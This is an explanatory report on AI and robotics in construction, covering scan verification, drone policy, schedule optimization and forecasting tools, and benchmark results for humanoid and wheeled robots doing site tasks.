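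Software that checks scans for installed parts can miss a part that is partly hidden. Suppose a cable tray hides four meters of a ten-meter duct, and the scan has points on five of the six visible meters. The scan covers 83% of the visible length but only half of the whole duct. If the software counts a part as installed only when the scan covers at least 60% of its whole surface, it will report the duct as missing. Better methods estimate how much of the part was visible from the scanner's position. No method can confirm a part that is entirely hidden, so the robot has to record it before someone covers it.

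**Drift.** Satellite signals are usually unusable inside a building, so the robot tracks its position partly by matching each laser scan to the previous one. In a long corridor with identical walls, the scans look almost the same from one meter to the next, and the robot can't tell exactly how far it has walked. A 1% error over 100 meters puts it one meter off, which could be enough to record a pipe on the wrong rack. Software can correct the route when the robot returns to a place it has already mapped. The Munich system did this but still made mapping errors around moving objects.

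The robot can also correct its position by comparing the walls it detects with the walls in the BIM, but this works only if the crew built the walls where the BIM shows them. If a wall measures 5 centimeters closer than the BIM shows, the robot may have drifted or the wall may be in the wrong place. Software that treats the BIM as correct will shift the robot's estimated position by 5 centimeters, and the report will miss any error in the wall's placement. *When to Trust the BIM* (2026) tries to distinguish between robot drift, a misplaced wall surface, and a misplaced room.

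Small parts are hard to identify in a scan because few points land on them. If the scanner's points are 10 millimeters apart at the ceiling, a pipe 150 millimeters wide gets about 15 points across. A 12-millimeter gas tube gets one or two, too few to tell it from a cable. Moving the scanner closer helps, but then the robot needs more stops to cover the same ceiling.

Better AI should help most with recognition. *Agent2BIM* describes a system that can recognize pipes and other components from one sample image, without new training for each site. Construction sites also keep changing. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) notes that new rooms or floors can appear within days, so a robot using last week's map may run into a wall.

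### Adoption in 2026

Contractors and investors are paying a lot for this kind of data. In July 2026 Procore, which makes software for managing construction projects, agreed to buy DroneDeploy for $845 million in cash, Construction Dive reported. The deal closed in September, according to Construction Dive's *Punch List* (2026). Procore wants cameras, drones and robots to inspect sites regularly and trigger the appropriate response automatically, Construction Management reports.

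Buildots, a Tel Aviv startup, raised $130 million the same month, bringing its total funding to $297 million, according to Construction Dive's *Construction Technology*. Contractors upload video of their sites, and Buildots combines it with the models and schedules. The company says multiyear contracts worth millions of dollars are now normal. If so, those contracts are better evidence of demand than the funding round, because contractors are paying for the product. They are weaker evidence of demand for robots, since a person with a camera can record the video.

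In ABC's survey, 36% of the contractors used drones, and 62% of those had spent between $1,000 and $10,000 on the equipment. All the drone users relied mainly on Chinese drones, 97% from DJI and the rest from Autel. A letter from the Office of Senator Hassan (2025) names Bechtel and Hensel Phelps, two of the largest American builders, as DJI users. Both have built nuclear weapons facilities.

The American government is trying to end this dependence. In December 2025 the FCC, the federal communications regulator, barred new models of foreign-made drones from the US market, though contractors could still buy and fly models it had already approved. Tariffs followed in September 2026. The rate is 100% for drones that weigh more than 25 kilograms at takeoff or carry thermal cameras, and 25% for certain smaller ones. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Bolsters National Security and Strengthens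 U.S. Supply Chains* (2026) sets lower rates for drones made in several allied countries.

Tariffs alone will not keep drones away from large projects, because the builder of a $5 billion plant would hardly notice if a $10,000 bill doubled. A ban would do more harm, because contractors would have few alternatives of similar cost and function, Matt Abeles of ABC told Construction Dive. In August 2026 the FCC proposed barring DJI models with laser scanners or thermal cameras, including ones it had already approved (Popa, 2026, *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved*). About a fifth of the drone users in ABC's survey use laser scanners.

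### What earlier knowledge is worth

If errors happen at random times, a weekly scan records each one 3.5 days late on average. Three evenly spaced scans a week cut the delay to 1.2 days, and nightly scans cut it to half a day. Going from weekly to nightly scans saves three days per error, as long as somebody looks at the results and sends a crew. If the manager takes two weeks to decide what to do, nightly scans cut the total delay from 17.5 days to 14.5.

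Three days can matter a lot in a crowded ceiling, because a pipe in the path of a duct is much easier to move before welders have joined and tested it.

Such errors are rare and slow to find by hand. Building Transformations' *Bringing AI to Bear on Autonomous Construction Site Monitoring* describes a project where software compared scans of more than 50,000 installed items with the BIM and found 14 critical clashes in a month. The automatic check saved more than 500 hours of manual work, or about 36 hours per clash. Few contractors would pay an engineer to spend a week looking for each mistake, so the software probably finds some that no one would otherwise notice until they held up another crew.

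No one yet knows how many days this kind of tracking takes off a project. Turner's results are in hours of labor, and the Munich trial tested only whether the robot could map the site. A proper study would compare the finish dates of similar buildings with and without frequent scans, or record whether each error held up work on the critical path. The closest evidence for fabs is McKinsey's example of the digital tracking hub, which did not need robots. The eight weeks it saved would be about 5% of a 38-month build.

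Eric Wetzel, who runs a construction robotics laboratory at Auburn University, told Sukel that builders also use the records to claim payment and settle disputes. A contractor may therefore have good reason to buy a robot even if it doesn't help the factory open any sooner.

Frequent scans would become more important if robots did the building. An up-to-date scan could have prevented some of the Jaibot's failed holes in Dubai. If robots did a week's pipework in a day, they would do as much work between nightly scans as crews now do between weekly ones, so nightly scans would catch errors no earlier in the work. Robots working around the clock would also leave no quiet hours for sending Spot around. But robots that hang pipe will need cameras, and they could use them to record each part as they install it.

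## Construction scheduling by software and AI

Scans by drones and legged robots show what crews have built so far, and the schedule sets the order of the remaining work. A bad order can delay a project by weeks even if every crew works quickly.

### The same tasks in two orders

Suppose a contractor is putting up a utilities building and a warehouse with one crane. The utilities building needs two weeks of crane time for its frame, then eight weeks of pipefitting inside. The warehouse needs four weeks of crane time for its frame, then three weeks of cladding.

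| Crane starts with | Utilities frame | Pipework | Warehouse frame | Cladding | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities building | weeks 1–2 | weeks 3–10 | weeks 3–6 | weeks 7–9 | week 10 |
| Warehouse | weeks 5–6 | weeks 7–14 | weeks 1–4 | weeks 5–7 | week 14 |

The ten-week schedule is four weeks shorter, without anyone working faster, because the crane starts with the building that has more work left after the lifting. The utilities building takes ten weeks on its own, so a second crane could not shorten the schedule further.

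Researchers call this the resource-constrained project scheduling problem, and *Dataless Neural Networks for Resource-Constrained Project Scheduling* (2025) gives the standard definition. Task i takes time dᵢ and uses rᵢₖ units of resource k, such as cranes or pipefitters. The site has Rₖ units of that resource. The planner chooses a start time Sᵢ for every task so that the whole project finishes as early as possible, under two rules:

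- If task j has to follow task i, then Sⱼ ≥ Sᵢ + dᵢ.
- At any moment, the tasks under way use no more than Rₖ units of each resource k in total.

A simple critical path calculation accounts only for which tasks must follow which. It gives ten weeks for the two buildings and does not show that starting with the warehouse will take 14.

### Why large schedules are hard to optimize

A crane can do 20 separate lifts in about 2.4 billion billion different orders, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need 77 years to check them all. Rules about which lifts must come before others exclude many of these orders, but the problem is still NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time.

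Researchers test their scheduling methods on a standard library of 2,040 problems, the largest of which have only 120 tasks. *Encoding Linear Constraints into SAT* (2020) uses this library. Real schedules for big projects often run to tens of thousands of lines, and *Using AI to generate and iterate schedules based on scope documents* (Cardoso, Borowiec and colleagues, 2025) mentions one with more than 140,000.

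Constraint programming handles the large number of possible schedules by ruling out many at once. Both buildings can be finished within 13 weeks only if the crane starts the utilities frame by the end of week 3. The warehouse frame takes four weeks, so it can't go first, and the software can discard every schedule that begins with it. *Solving the Resource Constrained Project Scheduling Problem with Generalized Precedences* (2010) uses a refinement called lazy clause generation, in which the solver records why each dead end failed so that it can avoid repeating the same conflict.

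Heuristics are rules of thumb that find a good schedule quickly without proving that it is the best. One common rule gives a free crane to the task with the most work waiting behind it, which happens to give the right answer for the two buildings. Other programs start from a decent schedule and keep swapping tasks until the finish date stops improving.

Simulation runs a schedule thousands of times with randomly varied task durations to show how delays in some tasks affect the whole project. Reinforcement learning trains a neural network on simulated projects, rewarding it for finishing early. Training is slow, but the trained network can pick the next task almost instantly if, for example, a crane breaks down.

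Finding the exact optimum matters less than the effort spent on it suggests. If the planner's duration estimates are off by 20%, a schedule within 1% of the mathematical optimum is as good as the optimum itself. Stronger AI will probably help more by supplying realistic durations and finding missing dependencies than by optimizing the schedule better.

### ALICE: generating many schedules

ALICE Technologies, a Californian company, sells software that generates schedules from a building information model or an existing schedule. The planner adds crews, equipment and rules about which tasks must precede others. The software then varies the number of crews, the space they use and the order of work, and calculates the duration and cost of each version.

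The consulting firm McKinsey, which has a formal alliance with ALICE, writes that the two have introduced the software to more than 35 clients, speeding up schedules by "up to 20 percent." It also describes a data center company that found more than 13 possible improvements and cut its baseline schedule, the plan everyone agrees on before work starts, by about 40%.

The 40% is therefore a cut to the planned schedule, and McKinsey doesn't say when the data center opened. ALICE Technologies' *McKinsey, ALICE announce alliance* omits McKinsey's word "baseline" and says that the client "reduced its construction schedule by 40%." The same article reports that Zachry, a Texas contractor, cut 28 days from a highway construction timeline, which could also mean either a shorter plan or an earlier opening.

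Suppose scheduling software cuts a project's planned duration from 20 months to 12, and the crews finish in 15. The planned saving is eight months. But if the crews would have finished in 18 months without the software, because experienced site managers would have fixed the worst mistakes in the original plan, the actual saving is three months. The planned saving is also larger when the original plan is worse. Part of the data center's 40% saving came from simplifying the schedule's logic, so some of those months may never have been necessary.

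The contractors on the Copthall tunnel, part of Britain's HS2 railway, used ALICE to gain more than three months of float, according to ALICE Technologies' *AI Construction Project Scheduling Software*. Float is the time a task can slip without delaying the project. More float makes a late finish less likely, which can be worth more than an earlier finish date, but it doesn't mean the tunnel will open three months sooner.

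### Why tight schedules slip

A schedule with no slack depends on many tasks finishing on time. Suppose three tasks must all finish before the production machines can arrive, and each has an 80% chance of being on time. If delays are independent, the chance that all three are on time is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. With ten such tasks, it falls to about 11%.

Using average durations does not solve the problem. Suppose each of the three tasks takes eight weeks with probability 0.8 and 12 weeks with probability 0.2, for an average of 8.8 weeks. The machines have to wait for the slowest task, which takes eight weeks with probability 0.51 and 12 with probability 0.49, or about ten weeks on average. A planner who schedules 8.8 weeks for each task will underestimate the wait by more than a week on average, and a large project has many points where work depends on several tasks finishing.

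Delays sometimes share a cause. If one storm would stop all three crews, they tend to be late together, and the chance that all are on time is higher than 0.51. But when software shortens a schedule by running more tasks in parallel, it usually creates more points where several chains of tasks must all finish before work can continue, so some of the planned time saving is lost on site.

### nPlan: forecasting delays from old schedules

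nPlan, a London company, predicts how late a plan will be instead of searching for a shorter one. nPlan's *AI FOR CAPITAL PROJECT DELIVERY* says that it trains its model on more than 780,000 past schedules. The model estimates a range of durations for each activity, and a simulation carries those ranges through the links in the schedule to give a range of dates for each milestone. An older method, reference class forecasting, compares the whole project with similar finished ones. That can reveal that the finish date is unrealistic, but, as nPlan points out, it doesn't identify which activities are to blame.

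nPlan tested its forecasts on activities that finished more than a month late. It had predicted over 85% of them, and nine in ten of the long delays it predicted did happen. If 300 of a project's 1,000 activities ran more than a month late, forecasts this accurate would catch at least 255 of them, with about 28 false alarms. These results are good if the forecasts came a year ahead, but much less useful if they came a week ahead. nPlan does not state the lead time in its description of the test.

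Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, tried the software on data from its upgrade of the Great Western Main Line. The actual completion date fell within the forecast range, and the forecasts for individual activities were 75% accurate, according to *Network Rail improves project forecasting and reduces overruns with nPlan*. The result for individual activities is more informative, because a wide enough range will contain almost any completion date.

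nPlan also publishes forecasts for projects that are still under way, which is a harder test. For the first small modular reactor at Darlington in Ontario, it predicts operation in August 2032, 840 days later than the owner's working plan. Six management decisions could win back 283 of those days, it estimates. Nine of the project's milestones have passed so far, and nPlan's date was closer than the owner's for six of them. Someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about a quarter of the time.

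Some big projects now use forecasts like these in routine management. nPlan says contracts on the £14 billion upgrade of the Transpennine railway in northern England now require AI forecasts for critical planning. The company's *No time to stand and stare* claims that traditional risk analysis for a large program can take up to six months, while nPlan's takes minutes.

Contractors are building forecasting tools too. Granath and Ulvås combined a simulation with a neural network to forecast a Swedish power line project for the contractor NCC, and updated the forecast every week. The model explained 92% of the variation in the data, but this was an early result from one project.

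When nPlan warns that the electrical fit-out will be late, the manager still has to find a second crew.

### Language models that write schedules

Cardoso and colleagues, who work for nPlan, describe a system called Schedule Studio that turns a project's tender documents into a schedule in about ten minutes. A language model first extracts the relevant facts, then writes a short summary of the project, breaks the work into smaller and smaller pieces, and works out which pieces must follow which. The planner can correct the facts and the breakdown before the model continues.

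A test of the system used documents for an American interstate highway upgrade. The system found all the relevant facts that human reviewers found, but it went into more detail on paperwork before and after construction than on the construction itself, perhaps because its training data contained more text about paperwork. It also didn't account for limits on crews and equipment, so it could schedule a contractor's only crane for two jobs in the same week.

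Cardoso and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the technology was not yet mature enough for large projects, and that a real project run on an AI-written schedule was at least two years away. nPlan now sells the system and says, in *Why AI couldn't build construction schedules before, and why it can now*, that it does "the first 80%" of the job in under an hour.

The most relevant test for chip plants comes from Intel. In *CONSTRUCTA*, Zhang and Yang (2025) hid some of the entries in a fab construction schedule and had OpenAI's GPT-4o fill them in. The schedule had 4,340 activities, with an average of about four links to others per activity, and the longest chain of dependent activities had 73 links. They compared the model's results when it was given only random rows of the schedule with its results when three kinds of help were added in turn.

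| Help given to the model | Missing entries right | Start and finish dates right |
|---|---|---|
| Random rows from the schedule | 14.6% | 8.4% |
| Plus definitions and textbook passages | 11.6% | 12.5% |
| Plus the activities linked to the one in question | 51.4% | 25.9% |
| Plus a small model trained on expert preferences | 56.9% | 37.3% |

General knowledge of construction hardly helped. Information about neighboring activities helped a lot, but most of the dates were still wrong. A separate score for "dependency analysis" reached 82%, but it measured whether the model could fill in an activity's status, floor, area and trade, not whether it got the links between activities right.

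Zhang and Yang counted an answer as correct when it matched the existing schedule, so a date that would have opened the fab sooner counted as an error. The test therefore measures how well a model imitates Intel's planners. GPT-4o is more than two years old, and current models would probably score much higher. Nobody has published the most important test, in which a language model plans one fab, experts plan a similar one, and both get built.

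For now, it is sensible to use the language model for reading and writing and a solver for the arithmetic. *Integrating LLMs and Digital Twins for Adaptive Multi-Robot Task Allocation in Construction* (2025) applies this approach to robots. When a supervisor reports in plain English that a delivery is late, the model converts the message into new constraints, and an optimizer reassigns the robots' tasks.

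Many contractors use language models for simpler tasks. ALICE's Insights Agent, which the American contractor Suffolk has helped to develop, answers planners' questions about a schedule in a chat window (Thompson 2026, *Agents of Change*). Such a tool mainly saves planners' time rather than construction time. New England Real Estate Journal reports that Suffolk also places AI engineers on its building sites, where they take part in project meetings such as schedule updates. *AI reshapes construction teams more often than it cuts jobs* (Loria 2026) covers a survey in which 15% of North American respondents said they had fully integrated AI.

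### How crews make and keep promises

Even with a good master schedule, foremen decide day by day what their crews will do. The best-known method for coordinating foremen is the Last Planner System, which the American researchers Glenn Ballard and Greg Howell developed in the 1990s. The "last planner" is the foreman, the last person to plan the work before the crew does it.

The trades first meet and plan backward from a milestone, such as the date a floor must be ready for tools. Each trade explains what it needs from the others before it can start. Managers then look about six weeks ahead and clear obstacles like missing drawings, materials or permits. Every week, each foreman promises only the tasks the crew can finish. At the end of the week, the group counts how many promises the crews kept and discusses why they missed the rest.

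A promise counts as kept only if the crew has completely finished the task. Ballard and Howell found that crews on ordinary projects kept about 54% of their promises. Projects that use the method well commonly report 70% to 80%.

The gain matters most when a crew depends on several others. If three crews must finish before another can start, and each finishes when promised 54% of the time, all three are ready only 16% of the time. Raising each crew's rate to 80% increases that to 51%. Improving this reliability may be one of the more believable ways for AI that directs human workers to speed up construction, as some growth forecasts expect it to. An AI system could check every drawing, delivery and permit for every task each night, which no site manager has time to do.

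The share of promises kept is an imperfect measure, because foremen can raise it by promising less, and a crew can keep nine promises out of ten but miss the one on the critical path. The evidence that good planning shortens whole projects is also imperfect. Cardoso and colleagues note that projects with better-constructed schedules tend to turn out better, but that people disagree about how much of this is cause and effect. A contractor competent enough to keep a clean schedule probably also has good foremen and reliable suppliers.

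### What a perfect planner could not fix

A planner that made no mistakes could eliminate most of the time crews spend waiting for one another. Other delays have causes outside the schedule, but good planning can reduce their effects.

| Cause of delay | What planning can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Crews or cranes in the wrong order | Change the order | Very little |
| Late equipment | Order earlier and do other work first | The supplier's production time |
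| Permits | Apply earlier with complete paperwork | The agency's decision |
| Weather | Keep indoor work ready for bad days | Wind too strong for cranes |
| Design changes | Set deadlines for decisions | Customers who change their minds |
| Curing concrete | Send crews elsewhere meanwhile | The time it takes to gain strength |

Permitting can delay a project by far more time than better risk management saves. nPlan forecasts that dealing with every risk it found at Chapelcross, a planned data center campus in Scotland, would save 43 days, but that the project would take 342 days longer if Scottish ministers took over the planning decision. nPlan says in *Build the infrastructure AI runs on. With AI* that 88% of data center projects hit setbacks before the foundations are in. ThinkSet Magazine's *Hyperscale Data Center Construction* (2026) predicts that AI will work within physical, regulatory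 and labor limits rather than remove them, and warns that it could bring new legal disputes.

Suppose crews on a 24-month build spend five months of the critical path waiting for each other and for cranes. Perfect scheduling would cut the build to 19 months, making it about 1.3 times as fast. A planner could save more by also changing where work is done, for example by moving pipework into a workshop.

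MIT and Suffolk estimate that AI could shorten a project's schedule by 22% to 25% (Thibault, 2026, *Suffolk, MIT detail where AI can shave costs and schedules in construction*). This gain is calculated rather than measured, and scheduling accounts for only part of it. *The six construction domains ripest for AI improvement* (Global Construction Review, 2026) lists the other five uses: design, offsite manufacturing, permitting, labor and subcontracting, and procurement. The full gain would reduce the 38 months Exyte gives for an American fab to about 29, still well above the 20 or so it gives for Taiwan.

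Robots would make good planning more valuable. The Jaibot in Dubai drilled for less than four hours a day, partly because drawings were late and crews had not cleared the floor. Doubling those hours through better planning would have increased the robot's daily output as much as doubling its drilling speed.

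## Humanoid and mobile manipulator robots on building sites

When late drawings or clutter stop a drilling robot, it stands idle because it can't do anything else. A general-purpose robot could carry pipe or sweep the floor in the meantime. Some developers are building these robots as humanoids, which are shaped roughly like people, while others prefer mobile manipulators, which have one or more arms on a moving base.

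### One general robot or many special ones

One argument for humanoids is that stairs, ladders, doorways and hand tools suit the human body, so a robot with a similar body could use them as they are. Much of the work on a site also consists of small jobs, such as moving a pallet, covering a drain or tightening a loose bracket, and no contractor will buy a separate machine for each. One general design could also sell to factories and warehouses, and larger production runs should make it cheaper.

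Special machines also take time to move and set up. Suppose a floor needs ten different jobs. A different special machine does each job in w hours, and a crew spends two hours bringing each machine in, setting it up and taking it away. A general robot needs those two hours only once, but works half as fast. In total, the special machines take 10 × (2 + w) hours and the general robot takes 2 + 10 × 2w hours.

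| Length of each job for a special machine (w) | Ten special machines | One general robot |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 25 hours | 12 hours |
| 1.8 hours | 38 hours | 38 hours |
| 10 hours | 120 hours | 202 hours |

Two hours is a plausible setup time, given a range from 15 minutes for HP's layout robot to half a day for Kajima's newer welding robot.

Specialized machines do better than humanoids on long, repetitive jobs. A humanoid with an ordinary tying tool would probably tie rebar at about the pace of one worker, while TyBot ties as fast as several. No human-sized machine could lift the bundles of rebar that IronBot carries. A wheeled or tracked base is also steadier than legs and uses almost no power to stand still.

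Google is a leading developer of humanoid software, but its *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* notes that a wheeled robot excels indoors, while a humanoid may do better on uneven ground. A fab has flat floors long before the pipefitters finish, so wheels would probably work for most of its fit-out.

Most of a robot's versatility comes from software, so a versatile robot also doesn't need a human body. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 models can adapt to a new machine in a few hours, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. The same software could control a wheeled base with two arms, a lifting mast and a rack of interchangeable tools. That design looks better suited to pipework than a humanoid, at least on floors that an elevator reaches. Better AI should also shorten the setup of specialized machines, which would weaken one of the main arguments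 for general-purpose ones.

### How general robots turn instructions into movement

Most robots still follow preset programs or perform a narrow, repetitive sequence under a person's remote control (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). General-purpose robots instead use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "pick up the bracket," and outputs a short series of movements. The robot carries them out, takes new images and repeats the process, often several times a second.

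Developers train these models partly by teleoperation. A person moves the robot's arms by remote control while a computer records the images and the movements. Training then adjusts the network so that its predicted movements come closer to the recorded ones. In the simplest version, it minimizes the average of

(predicted movement − recorded movement)².

This method has two weaknesses. An hour of teleoperation yields at most an hour of data. If the robot drifts slightly off course, it may also reach a position that no recording covers, where its next movement is likely to be worse. Developers therefore also record people correcting mistakes.

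Simulation provides far more practice. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) reports that the robotics company Skild AI first gave a soccer-playing robot drills based on human movements, then trained it with more than 140 years of simulated play against itself. At normal speed, 10,000 simulated robots would complete 140 years of play in about five days. Construction skills will probably need more real data, because a ball on a flat floor is much easier to simulate than a cable dragging through a conduit or a fitting that binds halfway onto its thread.

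Longer jobs also need a plan. Many humanoids use a planning model to work out the steps and an action model to turn each step into motor commands, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). Google DeepMind (2025) describes a system in which the planning model estimates its progress, looks up information if necessary and sends the action model one instruction at a time in ordinary language. For hanging a pipe, the instructions might be to fetch the threaded rod, screw it into the anchor, fit the clamp and check the height.

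General language models can also control robots, but the results depend heavily on how developers connect them to the robot. Anthropic found that its models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that already handled movement. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot. The model succeeded 25% of the time on an easy test when it chose ready-made motions using text descriptions. It succeeded 90% of the time on a harder test when it controlled the arms from camera images, compared with 30% for conventional robot software. Each attempt cost about $5.

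In RoboColiseum, a simulated test of leading language models, researchers removed the feedback that told a model how far each movement had missed its target. Success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and average time per task rose from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes, according to Xinzhiyuan's *Upset at the World's Top Arena RoboColiseum*.

### The car factory trial

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model. Apollo 2, a humanoid from the American company Apptronik, used the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and placed them in sorted containers. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to ifeng's *DeepMind Releases Gemini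 Robotics 2.5* (2026).

This was useful work in a real factory, which makes it better evidence than a laboratory demonstration. But Google did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts it covered or whether the robot kept up with the production line. The number of attempts affects how precisely the robot's success rate can be estimated. If it succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to more than 99%. With 960 successes in 1,000, the range would be about 95% to 97%.

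Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of extra training had improved the model considerably, and that performance dropped only slightly on the real line, ifeng reported. If retraining for a new job really takes only weeks, a contractor could justify it for a task that recurs thousands of times, such as fitting pipe clamps, but it would be too slow for a job that comes up once.

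Picking up brackets is also easier than assembling things with them. Google's results for the earlier Gemini Robotics 2, which Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports, varied widely from task to task:

| Task for an Apollo humanoid | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Pick an object off a shelf | 76.3% |
| Pick an object off a table | 68.4% |
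| Pick an object off the floor | 45.7% |
| Tie a trash bag | 44% |
| Screw in a light bulb | 36% |

The two light bulb results are relevant to pipework because a robot screwing in a bulb has to align the threads first, as a pipefitter does with a threaded fitting. When it unscrews a bulb, the threads are already aligned. Google says version 2.5 raised success rates by 30% to 100% over an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task. Even if the new model doubled the success rate for screwing in a bulb, the robot would still fail more than a quarter of the time.

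### Ten tasks for a simulated humanoid

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested a wider range of skills. The benchmarking firm gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practiced each of ten tasks five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. The firm then tested it on each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

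OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Every model also walked the robot to its goal every time. If those walks counted as full successes, Astra succeeded in all 40 episodes of these four tasks and 21 of the 60 episodes of the other six.

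The failures were concentrated in a few tasks. Across all the models, the robots placed only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and they put no laundry in the washing machine. The laundry result is worrying for cable pulling, because a cable, like a shirt, changes shape as the robot moves it. The conveyor result is encouraging for assembly, though the simulation leaves out the dust that can get into a joint on a building site.

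Results on real robots are weaker but improving fast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model completes one in ten of the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark that uses real robots. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in model charges. Playground, which tests robot-control software, also tracks five older benchmarks. The share of tasks in these that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in three months.

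Playground calculates that if the pace since September holds for another year, the best system would finish about 90% of the hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks, in about three minutes and for $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about 25%. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, but the sudden acceleration is also a reason not to rely on the older trend.

The projected savings come entirely from fewer failures, so each attempt would still take about three minutes and cost about $11. At 20 attempts an hour, that is about $220 an hour, far more than a pipefitter earns. Prices per token would have to fall, or a cheaper model would have to handle the routine movements.

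General models do not yet lead at every task. In RoboColiseum, four of them beat specialized robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four trailed a specialized model called Paimon at jobs such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. One model recognized a cooking pot but held it awkwardly until the testers told it to use the handles. The test predates GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which now rank first and second in Playground's index, ahead of every specialized robot model.

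### Why 99% per step is not enough

Most construction jobs have many steps. If a robot succeeds at each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes a job of n steps without an error with probability

pⁿ.

A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step job without an error about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If it notices and corrects nine errors in ten, only 0.1% of its steps leave an uncorrected error, and it completes about 90% of jobs.

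| Success per step | Job of 100 steps, no recovery | Job of 100 steps, 90% of errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 2% | 67% |
| 99% | 37% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 99% |

Recovering from 90% of errors therefore helps as much as making the robot ten times less likely to fail at each step, and it may be easier to achieve. A robot that drops a bracket can pick it up again if it detects the mistake. Google says Gemini Robotics ER 2 can check whether a task has succeeded and suggest corrections. The model also identifies the right moment in a task, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy. That figure does not measure how often it detects mistakes, but the skills are related.

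RoboColiseum reports an example of poor recovery from a failed action. GPT-6 Astra put a block in a box in all four layouts of the task when it had a record of its earlier actions, but in only two when researchers removed that record. In both failures it picked up the block, then kept repeating the same unsuccessful attempt to place it.

A faulty pipe joint can be harder to notice than a dropped bracket, because a camera would not reveal a slow gas leak. If a robot made 99.9% of a large fab's roughly 100,000 connections correctly, about 100 would still be faulty. People make faulty joints too, so crews pressure-test the pipes. They could test a robot's work the same way, but each leak would take time to find and fix near the end of the job, when delays are most likely to hold up the opening.

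Errors that the robot can't correct also limit how much labor it saves. Suppose a robot does 100 steps an hour and needs a person's help with 1% of them, for six minutes each time. One person could then look after ten robots at most, and fewer in practice, because several robots would sometimes need help at once. Cutting the share of steps that need help to 0.1% would raise the limit to 100 robots.

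### What a building site adds

**Weight and reach.** Six meters of ordinary four-inch steel pipe weigh nearly 100 kilograms. People use hoists for that, and a robot could too, but it would still have to guide the pipe into place. Even a 15-kilogram valve held 60 centimeters in front of the shoulder puts a torque of

15 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.6 m ≈ 88 newton-meters

on the joint, before counting the weight of the arm. A humanoid as tall as a person would also need a ladder or a lift to reach a high ceiling, while the Jaibot can drill at five meters from the floor. McKinsey lists climbing ladders and scaffolding and crossing uneven ground among the skills that would make humanoids more valuable to builders.

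Cable pulling can take even more force. Each bend in a conduit multiplies the tension by e^(μθ), where μ is the coefficient of friction and θ is the angle of the bend in radians. With μ = 0.35, three right-angle bends multiply the tension by about 5.2. A cable that needs 200 newtons before the bends needs about 1,040 newtons after them, roughly the weight of 106 kilograms. Crews use lubricant and winches for heavy pulls. A robot would mainly have to feed the cable in, watch the tension and connect the ends.

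**Dust and rain.** Concrete dust settles on camera lenses and gets into joints. Dirty lenses could be a serious problem, because noise or obstructions in the images lowered the scores of all four language models in RoboColiseum. GPT-6.1 Sol lost more than twice as many points as GPT-6 Astra. Rain should rarely be a problem once pipefitters start work indoors.

A robot can work long days despite a short battery life. If it runs for two hours and then charges for one, it can work 16 hours a day, twice as long as a person on an eight-hour shift. With spare batteries it could work almost continuously.

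A wheeled robot can usually stop safely by cutting power to its motors, but a standing humanoid would collapse. If a 70-kilogram humanoid falls and its center of gravity drops 80 centimeters, it releases about 550 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram toolbox falling 5.6 meters. Site managers would have to keep people well clear of it, which is difficult in a crowded corridor. This is another reason to prefer wheels for indoor work.

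### Experience on real sites and McKinsey's forecast

*New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* (Thibault, 2026) reports that small robots that repeat one task have done best on building sites so far, though that is beginning to change. Shimizu's painting arms, which learned by imitating people, are a step toward general-purpose robots.

McKinsey says in an undated article that large-scale use of humanoids in construction "may be a decade away," partly because they have trouble getting around busy, disorderly sites. It mentions a Japanese humanoid that can install drywall without help but has not been widely tested. McKinsey expects humanoids to start by preparing tools, cleaning, painting walls and unloading trucks. In ten or more years, it thinks they could do tasks such as installing pipes in tight spaces and pulling wire, with people still supervising. On industrial projects,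 it expects humanoids to work mostly in manufacturing.

McKinsey also says recent advances could shorten this timeline. If robot skills keep improving at even half the pace Playground has measured since September, ten years looks too long an estimate for the software. Making robot bodies that can survive a building site and proving they are safe around people could take longer than teaching them to fit a pipe. Wheeled robots will probably do some pipework on orderly sites well before humanoids are common there.

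The training could happen mostly away from the site. McKinsey suggests that contractors first have robots practice in a digital model of the building, then have people operate them remotely, then test them in a mock-up, and finally let them work alone for customers. During the remote stage, a skilled pipefitter in Ohio could help with a difficult joint in Arizona, which would ease the local labor shortage before the robot could do the job unaided.

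### A test for pipefitting and cable pulling

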